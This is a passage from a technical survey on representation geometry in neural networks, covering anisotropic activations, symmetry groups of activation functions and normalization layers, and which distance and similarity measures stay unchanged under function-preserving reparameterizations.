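They then tested whether the network depends on these dimensions as heavily as cosine does, by setting each dimension to zero and measuring the change in the model's predictions. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the dimensions that dominated cosine had almost no effect on the predictions. The mismatch was smaller in BERT. The dominant dimensions responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in a text, so the cosine between two words could depend mostly on punctuation and position.

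Later work qualifies the claim that these dimensions hardly matter to the model. In *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) examined the last layer of eight newer language models. In each model, between 4 and 38 of several thousand dimensions had extreme values for at least half of all inputs. Setting these dimensions to zero lowered next-token accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3% in Pythia-12b and from 49.9% to 32.2% in a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen dimensions changed accuracy by at most 0.1 points. In most of the models, the extreme dimensions raise the scores of frequent words such as "the". Two models, OPT-13b and Gemma-9b, lost less than half a point of accuracy when their extreme dimensions were zeroed.

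Large dimensions can matter a great deal to the output, but that doesn't make cosine over the whole activation a good measure of similarity for the network. Two contexts may have a high cosine mainly because both activate a mechanism that favors common words.

The strength of the dominance varies with the model and with which of its vectors is used. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found activations as large as about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B and an OLMo model. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) found that the average cosine between the last activations of different prompts was around 0.2 for a Llama and a Mistral model and around 0.8 for a Pythia model. The effect also occurs outside transformers. *Lost in State Space* (2026) fed ten unrelated sentences to Mamba, a language model that carries a running state forward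 instead of using attention, and found an average cosine of 0.9999 between the final states. Averaging the same network's token outputs over each sentence instead gave 0.45.

Parupudi's study, the broadest test of whether dominance makes cosine less useful, compares 19 similarity measures on 19 text encoders. It uses seven collections of sentence pairs with reference labels, such as ratings of similarity, and scores each measure by Spearman correlation, which is 1 when the measure puts the pairs in the same order as the labels. Parupudi calls an encoder crowded if one dimension holds more than 1% of the variance. The best alternative beat cosine by 0.055 on the nine crowded encoders, where cosine averaged 0.324, but by only 0.001 on the other ten. Euclidean distance was no better than cosine in either group.

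Removing the ten directions of largest variance raised cosine's score on the crowded encoders to 0.417 and eliminated 87% of the alternatives' advantage over it. Removing ten random directions eliminated only 10% of that advantage. Removing the large directions also removes whatever information the model stores in them, so this is good evidence for the explanation but does not fully isolate the cause.

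Training with cosine usually prevents crowding, but E5-Mistral, an encoder trained that way, still counts as crowded in Parupudi's test, and other measures did better than cosine on it. E5-large has high average cosines but no dominant dimension, and cosine works about as well on it as any other measure, so a common offset is a separate problem from a dominant variance.

The best single alternative on the crowded encoders compares the order of the entries within each vector, so only the rank of an extreme entry matters, not its size. This helps with the labels, but the network doesn't fix this measure any more than it fixes cosine similarity. A rotation preserves every cosine but can completely rearrange the order of the entries.

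Anisotropy does not necessarily make a model worse or make all cosine-based measurements fail. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, compared ways to measure how much 21 language models share representations across languages. Among their representative models, Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3-3B had the highest scores for applying English training to other languages. Both had an average cosine of 0.99 between random activations, and two directions held 98% of the variance at the layer where sharing peaked. A measure restricted to the highest-variance directions failed in such models because information about a text's language had moved to the remaining directions.

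Another measure is how often a token's five nearest neighbors by cosine come from other languages. Its Spearman correlation with the transfer scores was 0.90 across the 21 models. Subtracting the average activation before computing it changed the measure by only 0.003 on average. So cosine neighbors can be informative in a trained network even when nearly all its activations point the same way.

Timkey and van Schijndel's remedy was to standardize the activations by subtracting each dimension's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Cosines then agreed better with human ratings of word similarity in almost all layers of the models they tested. Dividing each dimension by its standard deviation multiplies the activations by a diagonal matrix, so the analyst is choosing a D based on a sample of text. Agreement with human ratings is a good reason to choose that D for predicting those ratings,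 but it doesn't show that the model uses the same scaling.

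## Which changes of activations does each kind of network allow?

Multiplying activations by the matrix diag(4, 1/2) can make one of two equally near neighbors eight times as far away as the other. Whether a network's weights can produce such a stretch depends on the steps just before and just after the activation. Some steps are compatible with every invertible matrix and others only with a reordering of the units, so two parts of the same network can allow different changes.

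### Activation functions

A layer computes z = Wx + b and then applies a nonlinear function σ to get the activation h = σ(z). Multiplying W and b on the left by a matrix A turns z into Az. If some invertible matrix B satisfies σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every z, the activation becomes Bh, and multiplying the next layer's weights on the right by B⁻¹ cancels the change. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown et al., 2022) calls the set of all such A the intertwiner group of σ.

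Rotations usually fail this condition. ReLU turns both (1, −1) and (1, 0) into (1, 0). If we rotate the two vectors by 45 degrees first, they become (1.41, 0) and (0.71, 0.71), which ReLU leaves unchanged. B would have to map (1, 0) to both of these vectors, so no such B exists.

Godfrey and colleagues work out the group for six activation functions. The last column below follows from their results, because reordering the units preserves Euclidean distances and rescaling each unit separately does not.

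| Function | Matrices allowed before it | Effect on the activations | Do Euclidean distances survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (linear layer) | All invertible matrices | The same matrix | No |
| ReLU and leaky ReLU | Reorderings and positive rescalings of units | The same matrix | No |
| Sigmoid | Reorderings | The same reordering | Yes |
| Bell curve (RBF) | Reorderings and sign flips | Reordering only | Yes |
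| Power xᵈ, d > 1 | Reorderings and nonzero rescalings | Each scale is raised to the power d | No |

Godfrey and colleagues also prove that, for ReLU, the group contains exactly the matrices that map the units' positive axes onto one another. A ReLU layer therefore fixes the directions of its units but not their scales.

They tested this on a five-layer image classifier with about 87% accuracy. They applied a random matrix just before one of the ReLU steps, froze the network up to that point and trained the later layers for another 50 passes through the data. Random rotations reduced accuracy much more than random reorderings with rescaling, as the theory predicts. They also rotated the activations of a ResNet-50 image classifier and counted the units that respond to a recognizable concept. The count fell as they rotated further from the original units, but not in two networks without an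 activation function at that point.

Other common functions, like the sigmoid, allow only changes that preserve distances. Zhao and colleagues list reorderings and sign flips for tanh. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, find only reorderings for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that many transformers use. Replacing ReLU with GELU therefore removes the freedom to stretch units separately.

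Gated layers allow individual channels to be rescaled again. The feed-forward layers of Llama-style language models multiply the output of a gate, which contains the nonlinear function, by the output of a linear map. Kim points out that one can multiply any channel of the linear map by a factor c and divide the matching weights of the next map by c without changing the final output. For example, if the gate gives 0.5 and the linear map gives 2, their product is 1. Doubling the linear map's weights raises the product to 2, and halving the next weights restores the output. Distances between these products are therefore as arbitrary as distances in a ReLU layer.

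A sigmoid layer also allows a change that the table omits because it involves a constant as well as a matrix. Since σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), flipping the sign of a unit's incoming weights changes its activation from h to 1 − h, and the next layer can compensate by flipping the sign of the readout weight and adjusting its constant. This preserves the Euclidean distance between activations but not their cosine similarity. For example, if two inputs have activations (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.1), flipping the first unit gives (0.1, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.1). The distance is still 0.3, but the cosine similarity falls from about 1.00 to 0.86.

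These lists contain the changes that researchers have found, and a network may allow others. Zhao and colleagues review proofs that some kinds of network allow no others. For example, tanh networks allow only reorderings and sign flips under certain conditions. Such proofs are harder for ReLU networks, some of which have hidden symmetries beyond reordering and rescaling. The proofs in the review cover feedforward, recurrent and radial basis function networks, but not transformers.

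A layer may have more units than it needs. If a unit's readout weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any values without changing the network's output, whatever the activation function. That unit can therefore add an arbitrary amount to every distance between the layer's activations. The entries marked "Yes" in the table hold only for layers without such spare units.

### Queries, keys and values

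A transformer's attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. For each position in the text, a head computes a query, a key and a value, each by a linear map. The softmax function turns the attention scores (the inner products of queries and keys) into weights that add up to 1. The head's output is the weighted sum of the values, multiplied by an output matrix.

Multiplying every query q by an invertible matrix M and every key k by M⁻ᵀ, the transpose of M⁻¹, leaves the attention scores unchanged, because (Mq)·(M⁻ᵀk) = q·MᵀM⁻ᵀk = q·k. For example, with M = diag(4, 1/2), the query (1, 2) becomes (4, 1) and the key (3, 1) becomes (0.75, 2), and the score is 5 before and after. Because queries and keys come directly out of linear maps, adjusting the weights of those maps can produce this change.

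Distances between queries and distances between keys then change in opposite directions. If (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are queries, this M puts the first at distance 0.5 from the second and 4 from the third. If they are keys, the distances are 2 and 0.25.

The values can be transformed separately from the queries and keys. Multiplying every value by an invertible matrix N also multiplies their weighted sum by N, and multiplying the output matrix by N⁻¹ cancels this change. According to Zhao and colleagues, each head has its own two free matrices, one for the queries and keys and one for the values, and the heads can also be reordered. Distances between the queries, keys or values of a head therefore depend on which of these equivalent sets of weights the network has. The product of the query and key matrices and the product of the value and output matrices do not change, and Theus and colleagues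 use these two products as the standard description of a head.

Many language models use rotary position encoding, which restricts the matrix M. This encoding groups the entries of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the position in the text, at a different speed for each pair. The score depends on q·Rk, where R is the rotation for the distance between the two positions. The scores stay the same at every distance only if applying M before or after each R gives the same result. Kim notes that this rules out most changes but permits multiplying all of a head's queries by c and its keys by 1/c.

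The condition permits a little more than that. A matrix that commutes with all these rotations can't mix different pairs, because they turn at different speeds. Within a pair, it can only rotate and rescale uniformly. For a head with 64-entry queries, this leaves 64 free numbers (a scale and an angle for each of 32 pairs) out of the 4,096 in an arbitrary matrix. Such a matrix can't stretch the two entries of one pair by 4 and 1/2, but it can stretch one whole pair by 4 and another by 1/2, which is enough to change which keys are nearest neighbors.

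The encoding does not act on the values, so it does not restrict how they can be transformed. Some models save memory by letting several query heads share one set of keys and values. Kim observes that the transformation must then be chosen for the whole group, since all its heads have to use the same one.

### The residual stream under RMSNorm

The residual stream is the running vector that each transformer layer reads from and adds to. To multiply it by a matrix D, every layer that adds to it must multiply its output by D, or the sum would be wrong. Each layer can do this because its last step is a linear map, whose weights can be multiplied by D. Godfrey and colleagues describe a similar restriction for image classifiers, where layers joined by residual connections must share one transformation.

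Reading from the stream is more complicated because the vector is normalized first. RMSNorm divides the vector by the square root of the mean of its squared entries, which is proportional to its Euclidean length. A rotation R doesn't change that length, so normalizing Rx gives R times the normalized x, and the weights that follow can undo R. No activation function acts directly on the stream's entries, so nothing else prevents the rotation.

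The stretch diag(4, 1/2) is not allowed. Suppose the stream has two entries, three inputs produce (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a layer reads the normalized vector with weights (1, 1).

| Stream | Normalized | Reading | Stream after the stretch | Normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 | (4, 0.5) | (1.40, 0.18) |
| (1, 0) | (1.41, 0) | 1.41 | (4, 0) | (1.41, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1.41) | 1.41 | (0, 0.5) | (0, 1.41) |

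After the stretch, the last two inputs produce the same normalized vectors as before, so only the weights (1, 1) give them the right readings. But with those weights, the reading for the first input is 1.58 instead of 2. The stretch multiplied the three lengths by 2.85, 4 and 0.5, and the normalization divided the lengths by the same factors. No weight matrix can restore these factors, because the same matrix applies to every input.

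To avoid this, D has to multiply every length by the same factor. That leaves rotations and reflections, with or without a uniform rescaling. The layers that read the stream don't need to compensate for the rescaling, because if every layer writes twice as much, RMSNorm divides by a length twice as large (apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero).

Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, uses the full rotation group O(d) to test a method for counting a representation's dimensions. RMSNorm usually also multiplies each entry by a learned gain, which a rotation would mix up, so Karasan moves the gains into the weights that follow, which sets the gains to 1. Karasan checked 25 transformations in five small language models, four with RMSNorm and one with LayerNorm. The models chose the same output tokens as before, and the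 log-probabilities of the test answers changed by less than 0.0001.

So in an RMSNorm model, every linear change to the residual stream that the architecture allows multiplies all Euclidean distances there by the same factor. This can't change which of two inputs is closer to a third.

This makes Euclidean distance a much better candidate for a privileged metric here than in a ReLU layer. Up to scale, it is also the only fixed metric that rotations leave unchanged. A rotation can turn any unit vector into any other, so an invariant metric must give them all the same length, and only multiples of the identity matrix do that. But metrics computed from data are also candidates. For example, Mahalanobis distance is unchanged by any invertible linear map, including rotations.

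It is less clear whether the network uses this distance. RMSNorm computes a Euclidean length at every layer, so the length is part of the network's calculation, but RMSNorm uses it to rescale every activation to the same length. The activations (1, 1) and (2, 2) are 1.41 apart, and the next layer receives the same normalized vector from both. Their lengths matter only because later layers add to the unnormalized stream. Adding (0, 1) to each gives (1, 2) and (2, 3), which changes the direction of the shorter vector more. A layer's response to the stream therefore depends directly on angles and only indirectly on Euclidean distances.

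The allowed changes also depend on where we record the activation. The learned gains come after the division, so we can set one gain to 4 and another to 1/2 and adjust the following weights to compensate. This stretches activations recorded after the gains, but the stream itself cannot be stretched this way.

### LayerNorm and the mean

LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, then divides by the size of what is left. For example, (3, 1) and (4, 0) both have mean 2. Subtracting it gives (1, −1) and (2, −2), and the division makes both (1, −1). If we rotate the stream by 45 degrees before LayerNorm, the vectors become (1.41, 2.83) and (2.83, 2.83). The second vector's entries are now equal, so subtracting the mean leaves (0, 0), while the first still gives a nonzero vector. LayerNorm therefore gives the same output for both vectors without the rotation and different outputs with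 it, and later weights cannot reverse this change.

Rotations that pass through LayerNorm don't mix a vector's mean with the rest of the vector. Karasan requires them to leave the all-ones vector (1, 1, …, 1) unchanged, because a vector's mean is proportional to its component in that direction.

LayerNorm also allows a change that is not a rotation. Because it subtracts the mean, layers that write to the stream can multiply the mean component by any factor without changing the output of the rest of the network. For example, the activations (3, 1, 2) and (2, 0, 1) differ only in their means and are 1.73 apart. Multiplying the mean component by 5 gives (11, 9, 10) and (6, 4, 5), which are 8.66 apart. LayerNorm maps all four activations to the same vector, so the layers that read them get the same input.

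The changes that a LayerNorm model allows therefore preserve Euclidean distances between activations only after each activation's mean is subtracted, and again only up to a common factor.

Theus and colleagues get a larger group of allowed changes by rewriting the network. They express LayerNorm as subtracting the mean and then applying RMSNorm, and they move the subtraction into the neighboring weights. The stream then contains only vectors with mean zero, and any rotation of them is allowed. Rotations preserve the distances between these vectors, so the rewritten network gives the same distances as the original does after the means are subtracted.

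### What counts as the same network?

Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, allows many more changes than Karasan does. According to Picozzi, any invertible linear change of a hidden layer can leave a language model's behavior the same, so the group of allowed changes is GL(d) rather than O(d). For this reason, Picozzi prefers to measure similarity between outputs rather than between activations.

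The proof replaces h with Ah and lets the rest of the network begin by applying A⁻¹, as Hu and colleagues also allow. In a transformer, however, the rest of the network begins with a normalization step, and the architecture has no weights before that step to absorb A⁻¹, so the new network needs an additional linear map there. The two papers do not contradict each other, because Karasan's group of changes contains ones that new weights can make, while Picozzi's also contains ones that require a new layer.

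Picozzi's experiment multiplies each model's hidden states by a random invertible matrix and then compares the models. This shows how much the comparison depends on coordinates, but not that weights in the original architecture could produce the transformed hidden states. Cain's experiments have the same limit.

There is a good argument for the larger group if the question is what a network's behavior can reveal, because someone who sees only the outputs cannot tell whether the network contains an extra pair of maps that cancel each other. Picozzi compares transformers with recurrent and state-space models, and a standard tied to the details of one architecture would not apply to all of them. The smaller group also depends on details that may seem irrelevant to similarity, such as the choice between ReLU and GELU.

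But the extra map proves less than it seems to, because A⁻¹ turns Ah back into the original activation h before the normalization step. The new network therefore contains both vectors, and measuring one step later gives the old distances. If extra linear maps are acceptable, it is also hard to see why extra nonlinear maps with exact inverses should not be, and the curved map in the earlier example showed that those can change distances even more. Under that standard, hardly any internal relation would be preserved, and the result would reflect how permissive the standard is more than anything about transformers.

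Rosario Freytes (2026), in *Architecture Before the Formula*, gives a general account of the disagreement. He distinguishes the function a network computes from the process by which it computes it, and argues that no criterion of equivalence is privileged independently of the scientific question. Once someone has chosen the question, mathematics determines which networks count as equivalent. He also distinguishes intermediate states that the process really has from those that are only mathematically convenient. A function can always be split at a convenient point, but such a split does not support claims about how the computation is organized. The paper is a theoretical proposal by a single author, and it does not choose a criterion.

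The question here concerns a given network, so Karasan's group is the relevant one. A theory that compares systems only by their behavior would have to use Picozzi's group.

Even the narrow standard is vague in some cases. Some language models use a single matrix both to turn tokens into vectors and to score possible next tokens. If the gains before the final scoring differ between entries, moving them into the scoring weights makes those weights differ from the token vectors. The rotated model then needs an additional matrix, which someone could argue makes it a different architecture. Theus and colleagues map the residual stream into one with more entries while preserving the function the model computes. But their matrices preserve all lengths, so the distances stay the same in the wider model too.

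### Rotations in compressed models

Karasan mentions two quantization methods that use the freedom to rotate activations to store a model's numbers with fewer bits. QuaRot (2024) applies fixed rotations to the residual stream and absorbs them into the adjacent weights. SpinQuant (2025) learns the rotations. Neither changes the model's function at full precision.

Rotating an activation before rounding it can reduce the error, because rounding is not invariant under rotation. Suppose a crude scheme rounds every entry to a multiple of one third of the largest entry. It rounds (9, 1, 1, 1) to (9, 0, 0, 0), losing the last three entries. A suitable rotation turns the same activation into (6, 4, 4, 4), which has the same length. Its entries are all multiples of 2, so the scheme stores it exactly.

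Rotation does not always help. This rotation is its own inverse, so it would turn an original activation of (6, 4, 4, 4) into (9, 1, 1, 1) and introduce the error. The best rotation depends on which activations occur, which is a reason to learn the rotation.

Rounding also changes distances. The activations (9, 1, 1, 1) and (9, −1, 1, 1) are 2 apart, but the scheme rounds both to (9, 0, 0, 0), so the distance becomes 0. The rotation turns them into (6, 4, 4, 4) and (5, 5, 3, 5), which the scheme rounds to (6, 4, 4, 4) and (5, 5, 3.33, 5). These are about 1.86 apart, close to the true distance. Two versions of a model that are equivalent in exact arithmetic can therefore differ at low precision, both in their outputs and in which inputs their activations distinguish.

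## Which similarity relations survive these changes?

A ReLU layer's weights can compensate for stretching each unit by a different amount, while the residual stream of an RMSNorm transformer allows only rotations, reflections and a uniform rescaling. The more changes a layer allows, the fewer relations between its activations survive all of them. The table below lists the groups of changes from largest to smallest. Each group contains the ones below it, so a relation listed in one row also survives the changes in every row below it.

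| Allowed changes | What all of them preserve | What some of them alter |
|---|---|---|
| Any one-to-one map | Which inputs share an activation | Everything else |
| Continuous maps with a continuous inverse | Topology, such as whether a set of activations forms a loop | Straight lines, and what a linear readout can compute |
| Invertible linear maps | Rank, subspaces, parallel lines, midpoints, and what a linear readout can compute | Angles, and which neighbor is nearest |
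| Rotations and reflections, with uniform rescaling | Angles, ratios of distances, and which neighbor is nearest | The distances themselves |
| Rotations and reflections | All Euclidean distances | The sum of absolute differences between entries |
| Reorderings of the units | Every distance that treats all units alike, including the sum of absolute differences | Which unit is which |

Klabunde and colleagues also list shifts, which don't fit into a single row because they preserve Euclidean distances but not angles.

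Suppose four inputs have activations at the corners of a square: (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A matrix that sends (1, 0) to (2, 0) and (0, 1) to (−2, 1) turns the square into a parallelogram. The opposite corners that started at (0, 0) and (1, 1) were 1.41 apart. They are now 1 apart and are the closest pair. Opposite sides are still parallel and equal in length, and the diagonals still cross at their midpoints.

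A linear readout can't give high outputs at both ends of one diagonal of the square and low outputs at both ends of the other, because the two outputs on one diagonal always have the same sum as the two on the other. Applying any invertible linear map first doesn't change this. But a nonlinear map that is continuous and invertible can move (1, 1) inside the triangle formed by the other three corners, and a linear readout can then give those outputs.

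In two or more dimensions, a continuous invertible map can move any list of distinct points to any other list of distinct points of the same length. For a finite list of inputs, such a map is therefore guaranteed to preserve only which inputs share an activation. It preserves more for a continuous family of inputs. If the activations for all hues form a closed loop, they still form one after the map, and the hues keep their order around it, but the spacing between them can change arbitrarily.

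Mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one variable from another, is also unchanged by every invertible map. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues rejected it as a way to compare layers in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). If every layer of a network is invertible, the mutual information between any two layers is the same, because it always equals the entropy of the input.

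### Too few distances or too many

If a layer allows every invertible linear map, no metric matrix fixed in advance survives, as the scaling argument of Yao and colleagues showed. If it allows only reorderings of its units, too many distances survive to single one out. Suppose one input's activation differs from a second input's by (5, 0) and from a third's by (3, 3). The third input is nearer by Euclidean distance (4.24 versus 5), but the second is nearer by the sum of absolute differences (5 versus 6). Reordering the units changes none of these numbers, so both distances survive in a GELU layer, whose known symmetries are only reorderings.

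Even among metric matrices, the choice is ambiguous, because reordering the layer's units doesn't change a matrix that has one value on its diagonal and another everywhere else. An off-diagonal value of zero gives Euclidean distance, up to scale, while a positive value gives more weight to differences in the layer's total activity.

In a ReLU layer, the scale of each unit is arbitrary. Dividing each unit by its standard deviation over the data removes this scale, but so does dividing it by its mean or its largest value. Each choice gives distances that don't change when the units are rescaled, and in general the three choices give different distances.

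Rotations and reflections are an intermediate case. Let X and Y be tables with one row of activations per input. Karasan cites a standard result that the two tables have the same inner products between their rows, XXᵀ = YYᵀ, exactly when a rotation or reflection turns one into the other. So the relations that survive are those that can be calculated from these inner products. They include Euclidean distance, cosine similarity and Mahalanobis distance, so choosing among them requires evidence about what the network uses.

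### Why Mahalanobis distance survives stretching

Mahalanobis distance is unchanged by any invertible linear map T because, as shown earlier, the factors of T cancel in v·Σ⁻¹v. Equivalently, if we whiten a layer's original activations and its T-transformed activations separately, the two results have the same Euclidean distances, so they differ by at most a rotation or reflection.

In the square, each unit has variance 1/4 and the two units are uncorrelated, so whitening doubles every length. The sides have Mahalanobis length 2 and the diagonals 2.83. In the slanted parallelogram, the sides have Euclidean lengths 2 and 2.24, and the diagonals 1 and 4.12. The Mahalanobis lengths, calculated with the parallelogram's own covariance, are again 2 for every side and 2.83 for both diagonals.

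Kornblith and colleagues prove more generally that any comparison score unchanged by rotations is also unchanged by all invertible linear maps if the analyst first transforms the units so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

The Mahalanobis distance between two inputs is also the largest difference between them in the output of any linear readout whose output has variance 1 over the data. It therefore measures how well a linear readout could separate the two inputs, whether or not the network contains such a readout.

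### When whitening makes all inputs equally distant

This interpretation suggests a problem when a layer has many neurons and we measure only a few inputs. Some linear readout can then produce any pattern of outputs on those inputs, so every pair is equally easy to separate.

Theorem 1 of Kornblith and colleagues shows that a similarity score unaffected by invertible linear maps cannot distinguish two networks of the same width if each network's activations on the n test inputs are linearly independent. Let X and Y be the two networks' activation tables, each with n rows, one per input, and p columns, one per neuron. Their rows can be linearly independent only if p ≥ n. Adding p − n suitable rows to each table gives invertible square tables X′ and Y′. The matrix A = X′⁻¹Y′ is then invertible and satisfies XA = Y, so it maps the first network's activations to the second's.

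The same argument works for distances between inputs. Let Y be the table X with its rows reordered. By the theorem, some invertible linear map T reorders the activations in the same way, so the set of activations and its covariance stay the same. T doesn't change Mahalanobis distances, so if it sends the activations of inputs 1 and 2 to those of inputs 3 and 4, the two pairs are equally far apart. We can choose any reordering, so all pairs of inputs are the same Mahalanobis distance apart.

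The argument applies to Mahalanobis distance and to every other distance that is calculated from these activations alone, does not depend on the order of the inputs, and is unchanged by invertible linear maps. With too few inputs, no such distance can show that one pair of inputs is more alike than another.

When p ≥ n, the covariance matrix has no inverse, because the activations don't vary in every direction. Whitening only the directions in which they do vary makes every squared distance equal to 2n. The distances are also all equal when n = p + 1, because the covariance is calculated after subtracting the mean. That is why A, B and C, three inputs to a layer of two units, came out equally far apart in the first example. When n exceeds p by only a little more, the distances are typically still almost equal.

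This limit is easy to reach in practice. In Karasan's main setting, a context has 192 tokens and each activation has 896 numbers. If the token activations are linearly independent, whitening them with their own covariance makes every token equally far from every other. Kornblith and colleagues point out that some image networks have more neurons in a layer than there are training images, so even the full training set would be too small to avoid the limit.

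With enough data, Mahalanobis distances become informative, but they still depend on which data are chosen, including how often each kind of input occurs. Suppose the data are the four corners of a unit square. When all four are equally common, the distance between opposite corners is 2.83. If (0, 0) and (1, 1) are instead three times as common as (0, 1) and (1, 0), the distance between (0, 0) and (1, 1) falls to 2.31, while the distance between the other two rises to 4. Using the training data doesn't avoid this dependence, because developers chose that mixture too.

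Analysts often avoid the instability by whitening only partially. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* multiplies activations by αI + (1 − α)Σ^(−1/2), where α runs from 0 for full whitening to 1 for none. The paper notes that some α above 0 is typically necessary because the covariance Σ is often singular or nearly so. Partially whitened distances are more stable across samples of data, but they no longer survive every invertible linear map, because the term αI doesn't change when a matrix stretches the activations.

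### What comparison measures assume

The distances discussed so far are between two inputs within one layer. *Deep Networks as Paths on the Manifold of Neural Representations* (Lange, Kwok and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes these from distances between whole representations, which measure how far apart two layers or two networks are over all inputs. Researchers use the second kind to decide whether networks have learned the same thing. Each of these measures ignores a certain group of changes to the activations, so choosing a measure also means choosing a group.

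| Measure | Changes that don't affect the score |
|---|---|
| Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) | Any invertible linear map of either network |
| Linear regression | Any invertible linear map of the predicting network, but only rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling of the predicted one |
| Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) | Rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling of either network |
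| Shape metrics | Reorderings, rotations and reflections, or any invertible linear map, as the analyst chooses |

CCA finds weighted sums of one network's units that correlate as strongly as possible with weighted sums of the other's, then averages the correlations. CKA subtracts each unit's mean, then compares the two networks' tables of inner products between the activations for each pair of inputs. Kornblith and colleagues show that both methods add up the squared overlaps between the two networks' principal components. CCA counts every pair of components equally, while CKA gives more weight to components with more variance. Choosing between the two groups therefore means deciding whether the amount of variance in a direction matters.

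Shape metrics find the transformation that brings two sets of activations as close together as possible and then measure the distance that remains. The analyst chooses which group of transformations to allow, such as reorderings or rotations, but every transformation in the group must preserve Euclidean distance. Otherwise the distance from one network to another could differ from the distance back, as happens with linear regression. To make the distance ignore all invertible linear maps, the analyst fully whitens both sets of activations and then aligns them by a rotation. More flexible alignments need more inputs for a stable estimate, and experiments on convolutional networks confirmed this.

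Kornblith and colleagues tested the measures on ten image classifiers with the same architecture, trained from different random starting points. For each layer of one network, they used each measure to find the most similar layer of another, and counted the match as correct if both layers were in the same position. CKA was right 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and two versions of CCA 1.4% and 10.6%. Guessing among the nine layers would be right about 11% of the time.

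This is evidence that in those networks the amount of variance in each direction carries information that CCA discards. But the test assumes that layers in the same position should be the most similar, and it doesn't favor the same group for every architecture. In ten transformers trained to translate English into German, CCA did better than linear CKA at three of the four points in a layer where activations were recorded. The test also doesn't show that any network uses the distances that CKA compares.

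Lange and colleagues treat a network as a path from its input, through each layer's representation, toward the correct labels. They chose not to whiten the representations, partly because Kornblith and colleagues argue that variance matters. Under both metrics they tried, trained image classifiers took paths far from the shortest one to the labels. One of their three possible explanations is that the networks take short paths under some other metric. They also say that infinitely many metrics are possible and that results will depend strongly on the choice.

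### A statistic that changes when the model does not

Choosing a statistic that doesn't match the architecture's group can have large effects. Karasan studied parallel analysis, a method for deciding how many dimensions of a set of activations contain real structure. It calculates the variance of the activations along each principal component. It then makes copies of the activations in which each unit's values are shuffled independently across tokens, which destroys the correlations between units, and recalculates the variances. Starting from the largest component, it counts components until it reaches one whose variance doesn't exceed nearly all of those from the shuffled copies.

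A rotation doesn't change the variances along the principal components, but it changes the shuffled copies, so it can change the count of components that exceed them. Suppose there are two units and all the variance, 2 in total, lies along the first. Shuffling that unit's values leaves its variance at 2, so the real component doesn't exceed the shuffled one and the count is 0. If we rotate the activations by 45 degrees, each unit has variance 1 and the two are perfectly correlated. Shuffling each unit separately destroys the correlation, so the largest shuffled variance is close to 1 when there are many tokens. The real component still has variance 2, so the count is 1.

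Karasan applied five rotations to each of five small language models and tested each rotated model on three collections of questions and documents, for 75 comparisons in total. In the median comparison, the count changed for 79% of contexts. The changes were usually small, with a median of 2 on counts typically around 39. But the test used these counts to score whether a context contained the evidence needed to answer a question. With the threshold fixed in advance, that decision changed for 26% of contexts in the median comparison, even though the model's outputs were the same.

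The full procedure also divides each unit by its standard deviation, and a rotation affects this step too. To isolate the effect of shuffling, Karasan ran a control without this step on the four models with RMSNorm, using one rotation for each. The rotation left the variances along the principal components unchanged, apart from rounding error, but 1,141 of 1,200 counts changed. Random variation in the shuffling explains very little of this. When Karasan repeated the original analysis with a different random shuffle and no rotation, only 74 of 1,200 counts changed, and no decisions did.

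Two other scores, calculated from inner products between activations, changed by less than 0.0000001 under the rotations. They also separated contexts with evidence from those without it about as well as the original score. The median chance of ranking a context with evidence above one without it was 0.70 and 0.71 for these scores, compared with 0.70 for parallel analysis.

No way of shuffling the activations can fix the problem. Karasan proves that no procedure that uses only the activations can keep each unit's set of values, give equivalent results after every rotation, and remove the correlations between units. A rotation can turn any direction into a unit's axis, so a procedure that meets the first two conditions must keep the set of values along every direction. Together, these sets determine the whole distribution of activations, including its correlations. The proof needs the full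 rotation group, so it covers the RMSNorm models but not the one with LayerNorm. For LayerNorm, Karasan gives a separate example in which an allowed rotation changes the count.

The size of the effect may be specific to this test. All the models were small, and the rotations used for the RMSNorm models tend to spread variance evenly over the units. Of 7,500 comparisons for individual contexts, 5,025 gave a lower count after rotation and 1,238 a higher one, but other rotations might give a different balance. In an RMSNorm model's residual stream, rotations also change the sum of absolute differences and the Euclidean distance computed after dividing each unit by its standard deviation, so the model fixes neither distance.

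### Rescaling a training path

*The Information Geometry of Representation Formation*, whose rescaling test was discussed earlier, describes a layer at each stage of training by its covariance matrix, scaled so that the total variance is 1. It uses the Bures distance between these matrices to measure how much the shape of the cloud of activations has changed between stages. Because this distance compares stages of training rather than inputs, the rescaling test is only indirect evidence about how stable similarities between inputs are.

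The audit rescaled the layer in the same way at every stage of each 100-update run. Tortuosity rose by 2.4% on average, but individual runs ranged from a fall of 1.5% to a rise of 7.1%. The paper therefore describes its geometry as specific to the coordinates in which the network trained, not common to all networks with the same function.

Whether changes of this size matter depends on the comparison. The paper's main finding is that training follows a less direct path when the network must combine more input factors. After 100 updates, average tortuosity was 1.25 for tasks with one factor and 3.43 for tasks with four, a gap far larger than any change in the audit. But the averages for two and three factors were 2.58 and 2.71, a difference of about 5%. A rescaling that affected one of these tasks more than the other could remove that difference or double it without changing any output.

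## Does training single out one similarity structure?

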